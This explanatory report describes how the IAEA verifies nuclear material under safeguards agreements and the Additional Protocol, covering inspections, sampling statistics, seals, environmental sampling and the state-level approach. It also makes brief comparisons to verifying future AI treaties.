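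Weak state systems make the IAEA's own work harder. In its 2025 report, the IAEA acknowledged that the effectiveness of safeguards depends "to a large extent" on these systems and on how well state authorities cooperate with it. It uses a questionnaire to help assess their performance and identify where they need support. In the year to June 2025, it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states.

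A state that wants a closer look at its system can ask for an advisory mission, a service that the IAEA has offered since 2004. The IAEA (2021) describes these missions as peer reviews, not inspections. The main steps are:

1. The state requests a mission, ideally a year ahead, and agrees with the IAEA on what it will cover.
2. The state assesses its own system and sends the results, with its laws and procedures, at least two months before the visit.
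3. A team of IAEA staff and outside experts, typically four to seven people, spends three to seven working days in the country. They read documents, interview officials and plant staff, and watch how people do the work.
4. The IAEA sends the state a report within three months, with recommendations and a plan for carrying them out.
5. If the state wants a follow-up mission, it usually takes place two to four years later.

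The team normally includes a safeguards inspector, but from a different section of the IAEA than the one that inspects the country. The host state agrees to the team's final composition. It may correct factual mistakes in the draft report, but it cannot have the recommendations changed at that stage.

These conditions probably make it easier for officials to admit problems, but they also limit what the missions can achieve. A government that neglects its accounts, or has something to hide, doesn't have to invite a mission. Only the authorities concerned, the contributors and relevant IAEA staff receive the report at first, and the host state decides whether anyone else may see it. Other governments therefore cannot use the missions to compare state systems. By October 2021, the IAEA had carried out only 24 missions in 23 countries, and in the year to June 2025 it carried out two, in Bolivia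 and Cameroon.

Those two countries were also taking part in COMPASS, a programme that gives state authorities longer-term help. After a pilot phase, the IAEA began a new cycle in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. In the year to June 2025, it ran 20 activities, including reviews of safeguards regulations, national training courses and a mock inspection. Xinhua reports that the IAEA had completed the programme's first regular cycle by November 2026.

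## How does the IAEA check a state's accounts?

The IAEA must make full use of a state's accounting system, but it must also check the state's figures itself. Paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153 requires verification to include "independent measurements and observations".

The two rules are compatible if the state counts everything and the IAEA tests part of the count. An operator weighs every drum of uranium oxide, and an inspector later picks some to reweigh. The number reweighed depends partly on statistics and partly on politics, because the governments that drafted INFCIRC/153 limited inspection days.

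### The design of the plant

The IAEA starts checking before any nuclear material arrives at a new plant. The state must send it design information as early as possible, including the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the route material will take through it, and the operator's plans for measuring that material. The IAEA uses this to draw the boundaries of the material balance areas and to decide where seals and cameras would help. It also selects "strategic points", the places that together give inspectors all the information they need under normal conditions. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to these points and to the records.

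Inspectors can then visit the plant to see whether it matches the drawings. If an undeclared pipe led out of a tank of plutonium solution, the operator could remove some of the plutonium before the first measurement point, and the accounts for the rest of the plant would still balance. Such a pipe is easier to find before the builders cover it with concrete. According to the IAEA's 2025 report on strengthening safeguards, inspectors have been making these checks at a plutonium-uranium fuel factory that Japan expects to complete in 2028. They have also been checking Finland's underground repository for used fuel, where it would be nearly impossible to recount the fuel after burial.

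If the operator later wants to modify the plant in a way that affects safeguards, the state has to send the new design early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures.

### Records, items and samples

In a working plant, inspectors compare the state's reports with the operator's accounting records, and the accounting records with the operating records behind them. The IAEA also sends the state a statement of each area's book inventory twice a year, so both sides can see whether their figures agree. These comparisons catch mistakes and careless fraud, but consistently false records would pass, so inspectors also have to check the material itself.

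They count items and read their serial numbers, then test whether the contents match the label. The right test depends on how much might be missing:

- If someone has emptied a container or replaced it with a dummy, a quick reading with a radiation detector may be enough. The IAEA calls this a gross defect.
- If someone has removed part of the contents, for example by swapping half the rods in a fuel assembly for steel ones, inspectors need a more detailed measurement. This is a partial defect.
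- If someone has taken a very small share from many containers, only accurate weighing and laboratory analysis will show it. This is a bias defect.

Used reactor fuel is too radioactive to handle, but under water it gives off a blue glow called Cherenkov light, which inspectors can examine from above the pond. The IAEA recently authorised a partly autonomous robot for this job. The robot reduces staff exposure to radiation and can also work in covered ponds.

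Bulk material often requires laboratory analysis. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, analyses many of the duplicate samples inspectors take, with help from a network of qualified laboratories in 13 countries and at the European Commission. Because shipping nuclear samples takes time, the IAEA also helps run a laboratory at the Rokkasho site in Japan and has an instrument that can measure uranium enrichment at the plant. The IAEA reports that in 2023 inspectors collected 565 samples of nuclear material and 600 environmental samples, which are mainly useful for finding undeclared activity.

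Inspectors also need to check the operator's instruments, because reweighing a drum on a scale that reads 1% too high would repeat the error. Under paragraphs 74 and 75, they can check calibrations, use their own equipment, and have the operator's laboratory analyse IAEA standard samples, whose composition the IAEA already knows.

### Seals and cameras

A count shows only what was present on the day inspectors made it. To avoid recounting everything at each visit, the IAEA seals containers and films places where someone might move material. If a seal is intact and nobody has opened the container some other way, inspectors have much less need to measure the contents again. The IAEA calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge".

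Inspectors had to remove the older metal seals and send them to Vienna for examination. The IAEA is gradually replacing these seals with one that inspectors can verify on site. By the end of 2024, it had also installed laser curtains at five plants in four states. The curtains detect anyone entering a storage area and can save inspectors from sealing each container separately.

Inspectors still have to review the camera footage. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorised image-recognition software at seven Canadian plants, which greatly reduced the time inspectors spent on this review. Cameras and other instruments can also send data to the IAEA's offices, and in 2023 the IAEA monitored 165 plants this way. It reports that its surveillance, measurement and sealing systems are available more than 99.9% of the time.

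A long interruption in monitoring is much harder to repair than a broken camera. In June 2026 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at Iranian plants attacked a year earlier, because its inspectors had had no access since (IAEA, 2026). Turning the cameras back on would not show what had happened in the meantime, so inspectors would have to find and measure the material again.

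### Significant quantities and detection times

The IAEA also needs to decide how large a loss it should be able to detect, and how soon. It sets the size in significant quantities, which allow for some waste in making a bomb. The deadline, or detection time, depends roughly on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives these values:

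| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Unused uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
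| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, including natural and depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

To make a bomb, a state with low-enriched uranium would have to enrich it further in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. A state with used fuel would have to separate out the plutonium. The IAEA therefore has more time to notice in both cases.

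Both sets of numbers are open to criticism. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less, so 8 kg may be too high. The one-month target is also longer than the time needed to make weapon parts from plutonium metal. A state that had secretly prepared everything else could finish the parts before the IAEA noticed the loss, even if the IAEA met its target. Shorter deadlines would require more frequent visits or more continuous monitoring, which would cost the IAEA more and disrupt plants more.

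### How many items to check

Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief who wanted 8 kg would have to empty four of them. An inspector could find the theft for certain by measuring 97 cans, but random sampling gives good odds with far fewer. The IAEA's usual formula is:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, β is the accepted chance of failing to detect the theft, and d is the number of items that must be missing to make up a significant quantity.

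The formula follows from the chance of overlooking an empty can. If the inspector checks n cans out of N, any particular empty can escapes with probability 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. For a 10% chance of missing the theft:

n = 100 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 100 × (1 − 0.562) = 43.8

The inspector therefore checks 44 cans for a 90% chance of finding at least one empty can. The exact chance is 90.6%, because the formula ignores the small change in the odds after the inspector checks each can.

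Changing one assumption at a time gives very different workloads:

| Case | d | Chance of detection | Cans to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 90% | 44 |
| A 50% chance of detection is enough | 4 | 50% | 16 |
| The significant quantity is 4 kg, not 8 kg | 2 | 90% | 69 |
| Each can holds 0.5 kg | 16 | 90% | 14 |
| The store has 1,000 cans of 2 kg | 4 | 90% | 438 |

Theft is easier to detect by sampling when the items are small, because a thief has to take more of them to get the same amount of material. It is harder to detect in a large store, because four empty cans are a smaller share of 1,000 cans than of 100.

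The thief could also take 10% of the plutonium from each of 40 cans. With d at 40, the formula requires only six checks. But each check would have to be accurate enough to show that 0.2 kg was missing, and a detector that only confirmed the presence of plutonium would miss the theft. Inspectors therefore combine quick tests on many items with slower, more accurate measurements on a few.

The calculation also assumes that the operator does not know which cans the inspector will choose. If he knew, he could leave those cans full and empty others. It also assumes that staff cannot move plutonium from a can the inspector has measured into one she has yet to reach. Inspectors can prevent this by sealing cans as they go or by having the operator stop movements during the count.

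### The ceilings on routine inspection

The IAEA may want to take a sample that requires more inspection than the agreement allows. Paragraphs 79 and 80 of INFCIRC/153 limit routine inspection, which is counted in inspector-days. An inspector-day is a day on which one inspector has access to a plant for up to eight hours, and 300 inspector-days make an inspector-year.

Because a kilogram of plutonium is more useful for a bomb than a kilogram of reactor fuel, the limits use "effective kilograms". For plutonium, this is its weight. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 1,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4% counts as 1.6 effective kilograms. In the table, E is the plant's stock or the amount it handles in a year, whichever is greater, in effective kilograms.

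| Type of plant | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Any plant with no more than 5 effective kilograms | One inspection |
| Reactor or sealed store | 50 inspector-days |
| Other plants with plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5% | 30 × √E inspector-days, or 450 if that is higher |
| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E inspector-days |

For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, the maximum is 30 × √8,000, or about 2,683 inspector-days, enough to keep nine inspectors at the plant for almost 300 days each. Because the formula uses a square root, a plant four times as large would have a maximum only twice as high, and the IAEA would have half as much inspection time for each kilogram of plutonium.

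The ceilings add up across a state's plants of the same type. A state with ten reactors, each with more than 5 effective kilograms, has a combined limit of 500 inspector-days, which the IAEA can distribute unevenly. If the state thinks inspectors are concentrating too much on particular plants, it can ask for consultations.

The ceilings give companies some certainty about how much disruption to expect, and they stop an international agency from expanding its inspections indefinitely. The drawback of a fixed formula is that the drafters had to estimate in 1971 how much inspection future plants would need, and the text allows changes to the maximum only if the IAEA and the state agree and the Board finds the change reasonable.

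The IAEA often uses much less than the maximum inspection effort. Paragraph 78 requires it to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed for effective safeguards. Under paragraph 81, a good state accounting system can reduce the effort, because inspectors have less reason to repeat the state's work when its figures keep matching theirs.

Other features of a state's nuclear industry also affect how much inspection it needs. Material in separate items takes less effort to check than powder or liquid, and a plant with few exits is easier to watch. Trade can also help, because when a state buys fuel from another state under safeguards, the IAEA can compare both states' reports on the shipment.

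The IAEA now also plans its work around the routes each state could take to obtain material for a weapon. Analysts estimate how long each route would take, and the IAEA puts more effort into routes that are short or involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. Two states with equally good accounts may receive different amounts of inspection if one could obtain weapon material much sooner. By June 2025, the IAEA had applied its revised method to 45 states, and the expected number of visits stayed the same or fell for almost all of them.

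### Sharing the work with Euratom and ABACC

In the EU, Argentina and Brazil, regional inspectors check plants before the IAEA adds its own checks. The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, has had safeguards powers since 1958, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and visit companies' sites to check that they follow European rules, as Foro Nuclear's *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors* explains. Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can penalise a company directly. Euratom also covers civilian material in France, even though France is a nuclear-weapon state.

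When the Non-Proliferation Treaty required IAEA safeguards as well, Euratom's members did not want two organisations doing the same inspections. They argued that the IAEA should check how well Euratom did its job instead of inspecting the plants again. The Soviet Union, among others, objected that this would let a group of Western allies inspect themselves.

The 1973 agreement between the IAEA and Euratom was a compromise. IAEA inspectors would attend some of Euratom's inspections and only observe where that was enough, but they kept the right to do more in certain cases. The IAEA also had to reach its own conclusions. This still left a good deal of duplication, so in 1992 the two organisations agreed to share more equipment and laboratory work, and to have one inspector do a task for both where possible. They still develop tools together, including software for reviewing monitoring data.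 The IAEA authorised this software for more than 20 additional plants in the year to June 2025.

Argentina and Brazil had been suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes, and in 1991 they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Inspectors from each country check plants in the other. An agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA came into force in 1994. Under it, ABACC and the IAEA should avoid unnecessary duplication, but each has to be able to reach an independent conclusion.

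The dispute over how far the IAEA may rely on regional inspectorates is about whether their inspectors are independent enough. A regional inspector does not work solely for the government being inspected, and may come from a neighbouring country that would be among the first to suffer if that government built a bomb. Argentina, for example, has good reason to want an honest account of Brazil's plutonium and uranium. If the IAEA repeated all of the regional inspectors' work, it would waste money and disrupt plants for little benefit.

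But a regional body only protects its members from one another. If they agreed to hide something, their inspectors might be under pressure to help, and in a body with only two members, few people would need to agree. Countries outside the region would have no way of knowing. They may also think it unfair if members of a regional body get lighter inspection. Japan, which had no regional partner, insisted on terms comparable to Euratom's before it accepted its own agreement, and a protocol to that agreement includes those terms.

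Sharing equipment with a regional or state authority is easier to justify than sharing decisions about what to measure. The IAEA can use the authority's camera if it can confirm that nobody has altered the images. Letting the authority choose which cans to measure would be much riskier, because the 90% in the sampling example depends on the inspected side being unable to predict the choice. A regional inspector could still take the measurement if the IAEA chose the can and could verify the result.

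### Keeping secrets

Inspections give the IAEA much valuable industrial information, which paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires it to keep secret. Even the Board and the staff working on a case may receive only what the IAEA needs to do its job.

Paragraph 8 further reduces the risk by limiting what the IAEA collects. A state can ask inspectors to read a sensitive design on its own premises instead of sending a copy to Vienna, but it must keep the document readily available for further examination.

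An analyst in Vienna can't consult the drawing when a question comes up later, and inspectors may not know whether the document they see on the second visit is the same one they saw on the first. Keeping the drawing in a locked cabinet with an IAEA seal would be one simple solution, and the state would keep physical possession of it.

The Board approved the present rules for confidential information in 1997, when the Additional Protocol was about to increase the amount of information that states provided. Staff classify information by sensitivity and can see only what they need for their work. The IAEA keeps its more highly classified information on a network isolated from the internet. The safeguards department's recently introduced chatbot also runs offline, on the agency's own premises. The legal duty of secrecy would not stop a hacker, and the IAEA's 2025 report describes a rise in both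 criminal and targeted attempts to break into its systems.

Secrecy makes it harder for other governments to check the IAEA's work. If the IAEA published more, outside experts could find its mistakes, but companies would have a stronger reason to resist inspection.

### Staff, inspections and cost

The IAEA's safeguards operation is fairly small for a worldwide system. In 2023, its 848 staff, from 95 countries, carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and spent 14,302 days there, or about four and a half days per verification. The material under safeguards that year amounted to 235,939 significant quantities at 1,367 plants and other locations. Inspections averaged only about ten field days per location, though many hold very little material.

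According to figures in Xinhua's report, by 2025 the IAEA was carrying out slightly fewer field verifications and acquiring over 50% more satellite images. Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go, but they can't replace measurements such as weighing a can of plutonium.

The IAEA spent €162 million from its regular budget on safeguards in 2023, plus €28 million from extra contributions. The total comes to about €13,000 per field day, which includes the cost of laboratories, equipment and analysts. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which eleven completed in the year to June 2025.

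The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, or 39% of the operational regular budget. Member states rejected a proposal to adjust the overall budget for inflation and kept it at the same amount in euros as in 2025. The amount of material under safeguards is growing, and the IAEA expects to need more money to replace ageing equipment from the late 2020s than it has received for this in the past.

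Some governments also pay late. In a statement on the IAEA's accounts for 2025, the EU warned that €124.2 million in regular contributions, nearly a third of that year's total assessment, was still outstanding. Late payments on this scale could leave the IAEA short of cash even when its approved budget is adequate.

The IAEA's budget covers only part of the cost of safeguards. Under paragraph 15 of INFCIRC/153, a member state and the IAEA each pay for their own responsibilities, but the IAEA pays for additional measurements and samples its inspectors request. The state therefore has to fund its own authority, and operators usually have to employ the people who measure the material and keep the books every day.

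## What does the Additional Protocol add?

An inspector who counts cans and checks seals can find out whether a state still has the nuclear material it declared, but learns very little about material it did not declare. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that the country had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared plants. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1997, was the main response.

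### Iraq before 1991

Iraq did some of its secret work at sites that inspectors visited, in buildings next to the ones they were checking. The inspectors had no right to enter those buildings, because routine inspections covered only strategic points, and a building without declared nuclear material had none.

A special inspection could have gone further, but only with Iraq's consent. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) attributes the failure mainly to these limits in Iraq's safeguards agreement, but adds that the IAEA could have done better within it. The agreement also gave the IAEA little information about nuclear activities elsewhere in Iraq. It poorly covered subjects such as imports, research that used no nuclear material, and uranium at too early a stage for full accounting.

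### Correct and complete declarations

A state's declaration is correct if the nuclear material it lists is where the state says it is, in the stated amounts, and complete if the state has left nothing out.

Suppose a state declares three plants, and inspectors find all the declared uranium in place. The declaration is correct, but it is incomplete if the state also enriches uranium from a secret mine at a fourth, undeclared plant. The accounts of the three declared plants will still balance, because none of the secret uranium passed through them.

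The IAEA was already responsible for verifying completeness before the Additional Protocol. Paragraph 2 of INFCIRC/153 gives it the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the Board reaffirmed this right in 1992. In 1995 the Board decided that the system should be designed to verify both the correctness and the completeness of declarations.

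The protocol gives the IAEA a better chance of finding material the state should have declared, but it doesn't put any more material under safeguards.

### How states agreed on it

The IAEA could make some changes under existing agreements. In 1992, for example, it changed the rules on design information to learn of new plants sooner. Other changes required states to accept new obligations, so the secretariat produced a draft protocol in May 1996. A committee of member states negotiated the text from July 1996 to April 1997.

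Some governments mainly wanted to strengthen the IAEA, while others were more concerned about the cost of safeguards and the burden on industry. Rosenthal and colleagues list several things that helped them agree, including American leadership and worries about North Korea. Iraq had just lost a war and could not influence the discussions.

They also think the protocol could not have passed if the five nuclear-weapon states had refused to take part. The United States accepted all of its measures. Russia and China accepted only those relevant to their links with states without nuclear weapons. Under the model text, the nuclear-weapon states need only identify the measures they consider useful and consistent with their treaty obligations, so they remained free to choose which to accept.

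### What a state has to declare

Besides making it harder to keep an inspector out by not replying, the protocol widens what the state must report. The main additions are:

- research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material
- a map of each nuclear site and a description of every building on it, including what the building is for
- the manufacture of listed equipment, such as rotor tubes for enrichment centrifuges, and the scale of each operation
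- uranium mines, and stocks of more than 10 tonnes of uranium that is not yet pure enough for full accounting
- exports of listed nuclear equipment, with the quantity, the destination and the date
- plans for developing the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years.

States must submit most of this information within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force and update it every May. They report equipment exports every quarter. If the IAEA asks, an importing state must confirm what the exporter has reported, so the agency can compare two governments' accounts of the same sale.

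These declarations help the IAEA because a state building a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, people who know how to run them, and somewhere to put them, as well as uranium. If a state declares a factory making thousands of rotor tubes but has only a small enrichment plant, the IAEA can ask where the tubes are going.

The negotiators left some large gaps. The equipment lists cover only items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so they omit general-purpose machine tools that could make centrifuge parts. The final text requires routine reports only of exports and provides for no systematic verification, although the secretariat had proposed that states report both imports and exports and that the IAEA verify them.

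Some governments also faced constitutional limits on what they could demand from citizens and companies, so the protocol requires less information about private research. A state must declare all fuel-cycle research that it funds, authorises or controls. For other private research, it only has to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information, and only if the work relates to enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of nuclear waste. Basic scientific research is exempt.

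The state also draws the boundary of each site, and it could try to hide a building by leaving it just outside. The protocol makes this harder by requiring the site to include nearby installations that provide essential services to the plant, such as waste treatment. The IAEA can also ask about a place outside the boundary if it thinks the work there might be connected to the site.

### Complementary access

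The protocol calls its additional visits complementary access. Inspectors' rights depend on where they want to go:

| Place | Reason for access | If the state says it cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site; declared mines, uranium stocks and similar locations | To check selectively that there is no undeclared material or activity | The protocol offers no alternative |
| A decommissioned plant | To confirm that it is out of use | The protocol offers no alternative |
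| Declared research centres and equipment factories outside nuclear sites | To resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means |
| Any other place the IAEA names | To take environmental samples that may resolve a question or inconsistency | The state must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA nearby or by other means |

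The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check a plant's design, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. This is the closest the protocol comes to a direct remedy for the safeguards failure in Iraq, because inspectors can enter an unexplained building next door the same morning they notice it.

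For example, suppose a satellite image shows a new hall that is missing from a site map:

1. The IAEA asks the state about the hall, and the state replies that it is a warehouse.
2. If the answer doesn't settle the matter, inspectors who are on the site for a routine inspection ask to see the hall in two hours.
3. They look around, measure radiation and wipe surfaces to collect dust for analysis.
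4. Within 60 days, the IAEA tells the state what it did. It has to report any result on the question within 30 days of establishing it.

The IAEA can visit before hearing the state's explanation if waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit, but it must hear the explanation before drawing any conclusion.

Inspectors would have fewer rights if the hall were miles from any nuclear site. They could take environmental samples, but they could look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples didn't resolve the question.

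The IAEA's right to complementary access is limited. Article 4 bars it from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying the new declarations, so it cannot work through a state's list of factories. To visit anywhere other than nuclear sites and declared stocks of material, it needs a specific question about the information the state has provided. Visits normally take place during working hours.

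Inspectors would probably find more with a broader right of access, but governments would have had to open any factory or office to foreign officials without a stated reason. The compromise works best when the IAEA already has a clue. If a state has hidden a plant without raising suspicion, the IAEA has no question to ask and no particular place to visit.

### Environmental sampling

A day's notice would be enough to remove documents or computers, but it is very hard to remove every trace of nuclear material from a building. Enrichment and reprocessing leave tiny particles on walls, floors and equipment. A laboratory can measure the isotopes in a particle collected on a cloth and compare them with what the state says it does there. If the state has declared only uranium enriched to 5% at a plant, it would need to explain a particle enriched to 60%.

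The particles may have an innocent explanation, since second-hand equipment can carry them in from another country. The IAEA also checks for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory mistake or contamination from elsewhere before it raises the result with the state.

By approving the protocol, the Board extended environmental sampling to places other than declared nuclear plants. It was more cautious about wide-area sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to look for signs of a secret nuclear plant. The IAEA may not request access for this until the Board has approved the method and the detailed arrangements. Computing lacks the material traces that environmental sampling depends on, since a chip leaves no dust to show which calculations it performed.

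### Managed access

Some of the places that inspectors can now enter contain sensitive information. Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access, which means arranging the visit so that inspectors can do their work without seeing that information. A state may ask for this to protect commercial secrets, to meet safety or security rules, or to avoid spreading knowledge that would help someone build a bomb. It can tell the IAEA in advance which places may need managed access.

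At a centrifuge factory, for example, staff might cover a machine's control panel and lead inspectors along a marked route. Inspectors could still wipe surfaces for samples and look for equipment that didn't fit the declared use. But the company could not close off the part of the building the inspectors had questions about, because the arrangements must still let the IAEA provide "credible assurance" that there is no undeclared material or activity at the location.

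The text doesn't specify who decides when the two sides disagree about how much to cover. The general rules of the safeguards agreement still apply, so a dispute could go to arbitration or, if the matter were urgent, to the Board. Either would take longer than the visit, so inspectors and their hosts have to work out most such disagreements on the spot.

### Judging the state as a whole

The IAEA combines three kinds of information about each state: what the state reports, what the IAEA learns from its own work, and information from other sources. These other sources include scientific papers, trade data, satellite images and what other governments choose to share. In 2014 the IAEA was receiving around 700,000 accounting entries a year, but only about 2,100 declarations under Additional Protocols and 150 reports of refused attempts to buy nuclear goods.

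Staff first check each piece of information for errors, then compare it with the rest. For example, if two states run a joint research project, both should have declared it. If a scientific paper describes an experiment with uranium, that uranium should appear in the state's accounts. The IAEA also checks reported stocks of depleted uranium against its directory of radiotherapy centres, because some medical machines use the metal as shielding.

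The process from these comparisons to a yearly conclusion runs as follows:

1. A state evaluation group, led by the officer responsible for the country, looks for inconsistencies across all the information.
2. The IAEA asks the state about them and may follow up with an inspection or complementary access.
3. The group writes a report, which an internal committee reviews before it recommends a conclusion to the Director General.
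4. The Director General reports the conclusions for all states to the Board.

Information from other governments is a very small part of the total, but a single photograph might reveal a plant that is missing from hundreds of thousands of accounting entries. Governments have their own reasons for sharing intelligence, and it may be wrong. The IAEA reported in 2014 that some of what it had received proved accurate and some lacked credibility. The IAEA raises such information with the state concerned before taking any other action on it.

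### The dispute over the state-level approach

The IAEA also began using this picture of the whole state to decide how much to inspect. Under rules from the 1980s, the checks at a plant depended on the type of plant and the material in it. The rules assumed that any state might already have everything else it needed to turn diverted material into a bomb. From 2001 the IAEA wrote individual plans for states that had received its broader conclusion, and later proposed doing so for every state.

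In September 2012, the IAEA's member states asked for a report on this state-level approach. The report arrived in August 2013 and led to more questions at the Board's next meeting. The secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014, then produced a long supplementary document.

Its reassurances give a good idea of what governments were worried about. The IAEA promised that the approach would create no new rights or obligations and would not replace the Additional Protocol in states that had not accepted one. When analysts worked out how a state could obtain material for a bomb, they would consider what was technically possible and make no judgement about whether the state intended to do it. Differences between states' plans would depend on six factors and no others:

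- the state's agreements and the IAEA's existing conclusion about it
- its nuclear industry and technical abilities
- the quality of its accounting system
- whether particular safeguards measures would work there
- its cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's past experience in the state.

Cooperation includes accepting inspectors and issuing visas, so a refusal may now affect how the IAEA plans its inspections in that state.

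The argument for individual plans is that treating all states alike wastes effort. In 2014 the 53 states with such plans held 75% of all nuclear material under safeguards but accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol held 2% of the material and took more than 20% of the budget, at least 15 times as much per unit of material. This comparison exaggerates the savings, because small stocks cost more to inspect per kilogram and the second group included Iran, where the IAEA had an unusual amount to investigate.

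Critics could accept all of this and still worry about the IAEA's discretion. Under a fixed rule, a government can see that its neighbour receives the same inspections. Under the state-level approach, the IAEA follows the same procedure for every state, but the resulting inspections may differ, and the plans are internal documents. The IAEA discusses relevant parts with the state concerned, but other governments cannot compare the full plans. The six factors limit favouritism only if the people applying them are impartial, and outsiders largely have to trust that they are. In June 2026, the EU supported the approach but said it looked forward to more information about it.

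### The broader conclusion

The IAEA can draw the broader conclusion about a state with both agreements only if it has found no sign that the state diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activity. It must also have done enough checking to support those findings and have addressed every inconsistency it identified. Even then, the IAEA claims only credible assurance, because absolute assurance is impossible.

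The IAEA first drew this conclusion for a state in 1999, and it did so for 75 states in both 2024 and 2025. States with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement are not eligible. For 31 of them, the IAEA could conclude in 2024 only that declared material had remained in peaceful use.

States can wait a long time for the broader conclusion. Morocco's protocol entered into force in April 2011, but the IAEA first drew the conclusion for it in the report for 2024. A long evaluation doesn't necessarily mean the IAEA is suspicious, but its annual statement puts all states still under evaluation in one category, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular state is slow with its paperwork or has failed to answer a serious question.

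A state can also be denied the broader conclusion because of circumstances beyond its control. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025 because the IAEA could not verify some of its declared material. The EU noted that the IAEA had found nothing there to suggest a proliferation concern. In Iran, the IAEA could not reach even the narrower conclusion about declared material at key plants, including the stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

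### The detection record before and after the reform

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared how well different nuclear verification systems had caught violations. The older safeguards, which concentrated on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. But in every such case, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Baker found "zero known major failures" for comprehensive safeguards agreements combined with Additional Protocols.

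He found the same for the strongest systems for verifying nuclear test bans and arms treaties between the United States and Russia. But he found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of these systems. A system that caught only half of all violators would have one chance in eight of catching three out of three. Even if every attempt eventually became known, we would need to see 29 attempts, all of them caught, to be 95% confident that a system caught at least 90% of violators.

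That assumption is doubtful, because a secret programme can stay hidden for a long time. In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s, partly with undeclared material. Iran had no Additional Protocol in force in those years, so this was a failure of the older system and doesn't contradict Baker. But the finding came more than 20 years after the programme ended. If a state with both agreements had started a similar programme in 2010, outsiders might not know yet.

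The clean record among states with Additional Protocols may also partly reflect which governments volunteered for stricter inspection, since a government that plans to cheat has good reason to avoid it. Rosenthal and colleagues named six treaty members without nuclear weapons that had more than one nuclear plant but no protocol in force in 2009: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. By the end of 2025, only Mexico had brought one into force, according to a list from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Algeria and Iran had signed protocols but not brought them into force, although Iran applied its protocol provisionally for some years before suspending it.

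The number of known attempts could also be small because the greater risk of detection deters governments from trying. Baker's figures cannot separate deterrence from a lack of interest in the bomb, and most states with both agreements have probably never wanted one. However, the IAEA reported in 2014 that evaluating all the information about a state, one of the newer methods, had in a number of cases uncovered material and activities the state should have declared.

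Inspectors do not make all such discoveries on their own. Baker describes tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and their own satellites, as one of the main ways the IAEA learns where to look for secret plants. A new inspectorate could copy every article of the Additional Protocol and still do worse than the IAEA if governments did not share intelligence with it. Shared intelligence would matter particularly in a search for hidden data centres, where inspectors would have no equivalent of uranium dust to confirm a tip.

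## What has happened when states refused inspectors or access?

Safeguards agreements let states reject particular inspectors, and some states have done so while admitting others, which has reduced the expertise of inspection teams. North Korea and Iran have also kept the IAEA entirely out of places it had a right to inspect, which no agreement allows. As a result, other governments have been left unsure what happened to enough nuclear material for several bombs.

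### Screening by nationality and language

A state does not have to explain why it rejects an inspector, so it can exclude whole groups. Some governments have rejected inspectors from countries they had no diplomatic relations with, and others have asked for inspectors who speak a particular language. In 1981 Roger Richter, an American who had just resigned as an IAEA inspector, told a US Senate committee that only Soviet and Hungarian nationals had inspected Iraq's plants since 1976. Those inspectors may have done the job well, since they worked for the IAEA rather than their own governments. But Iraq was on good terms with both governments, and a state that can choose its inspectors' nationality will probably pick one it expects to cause less trouble.

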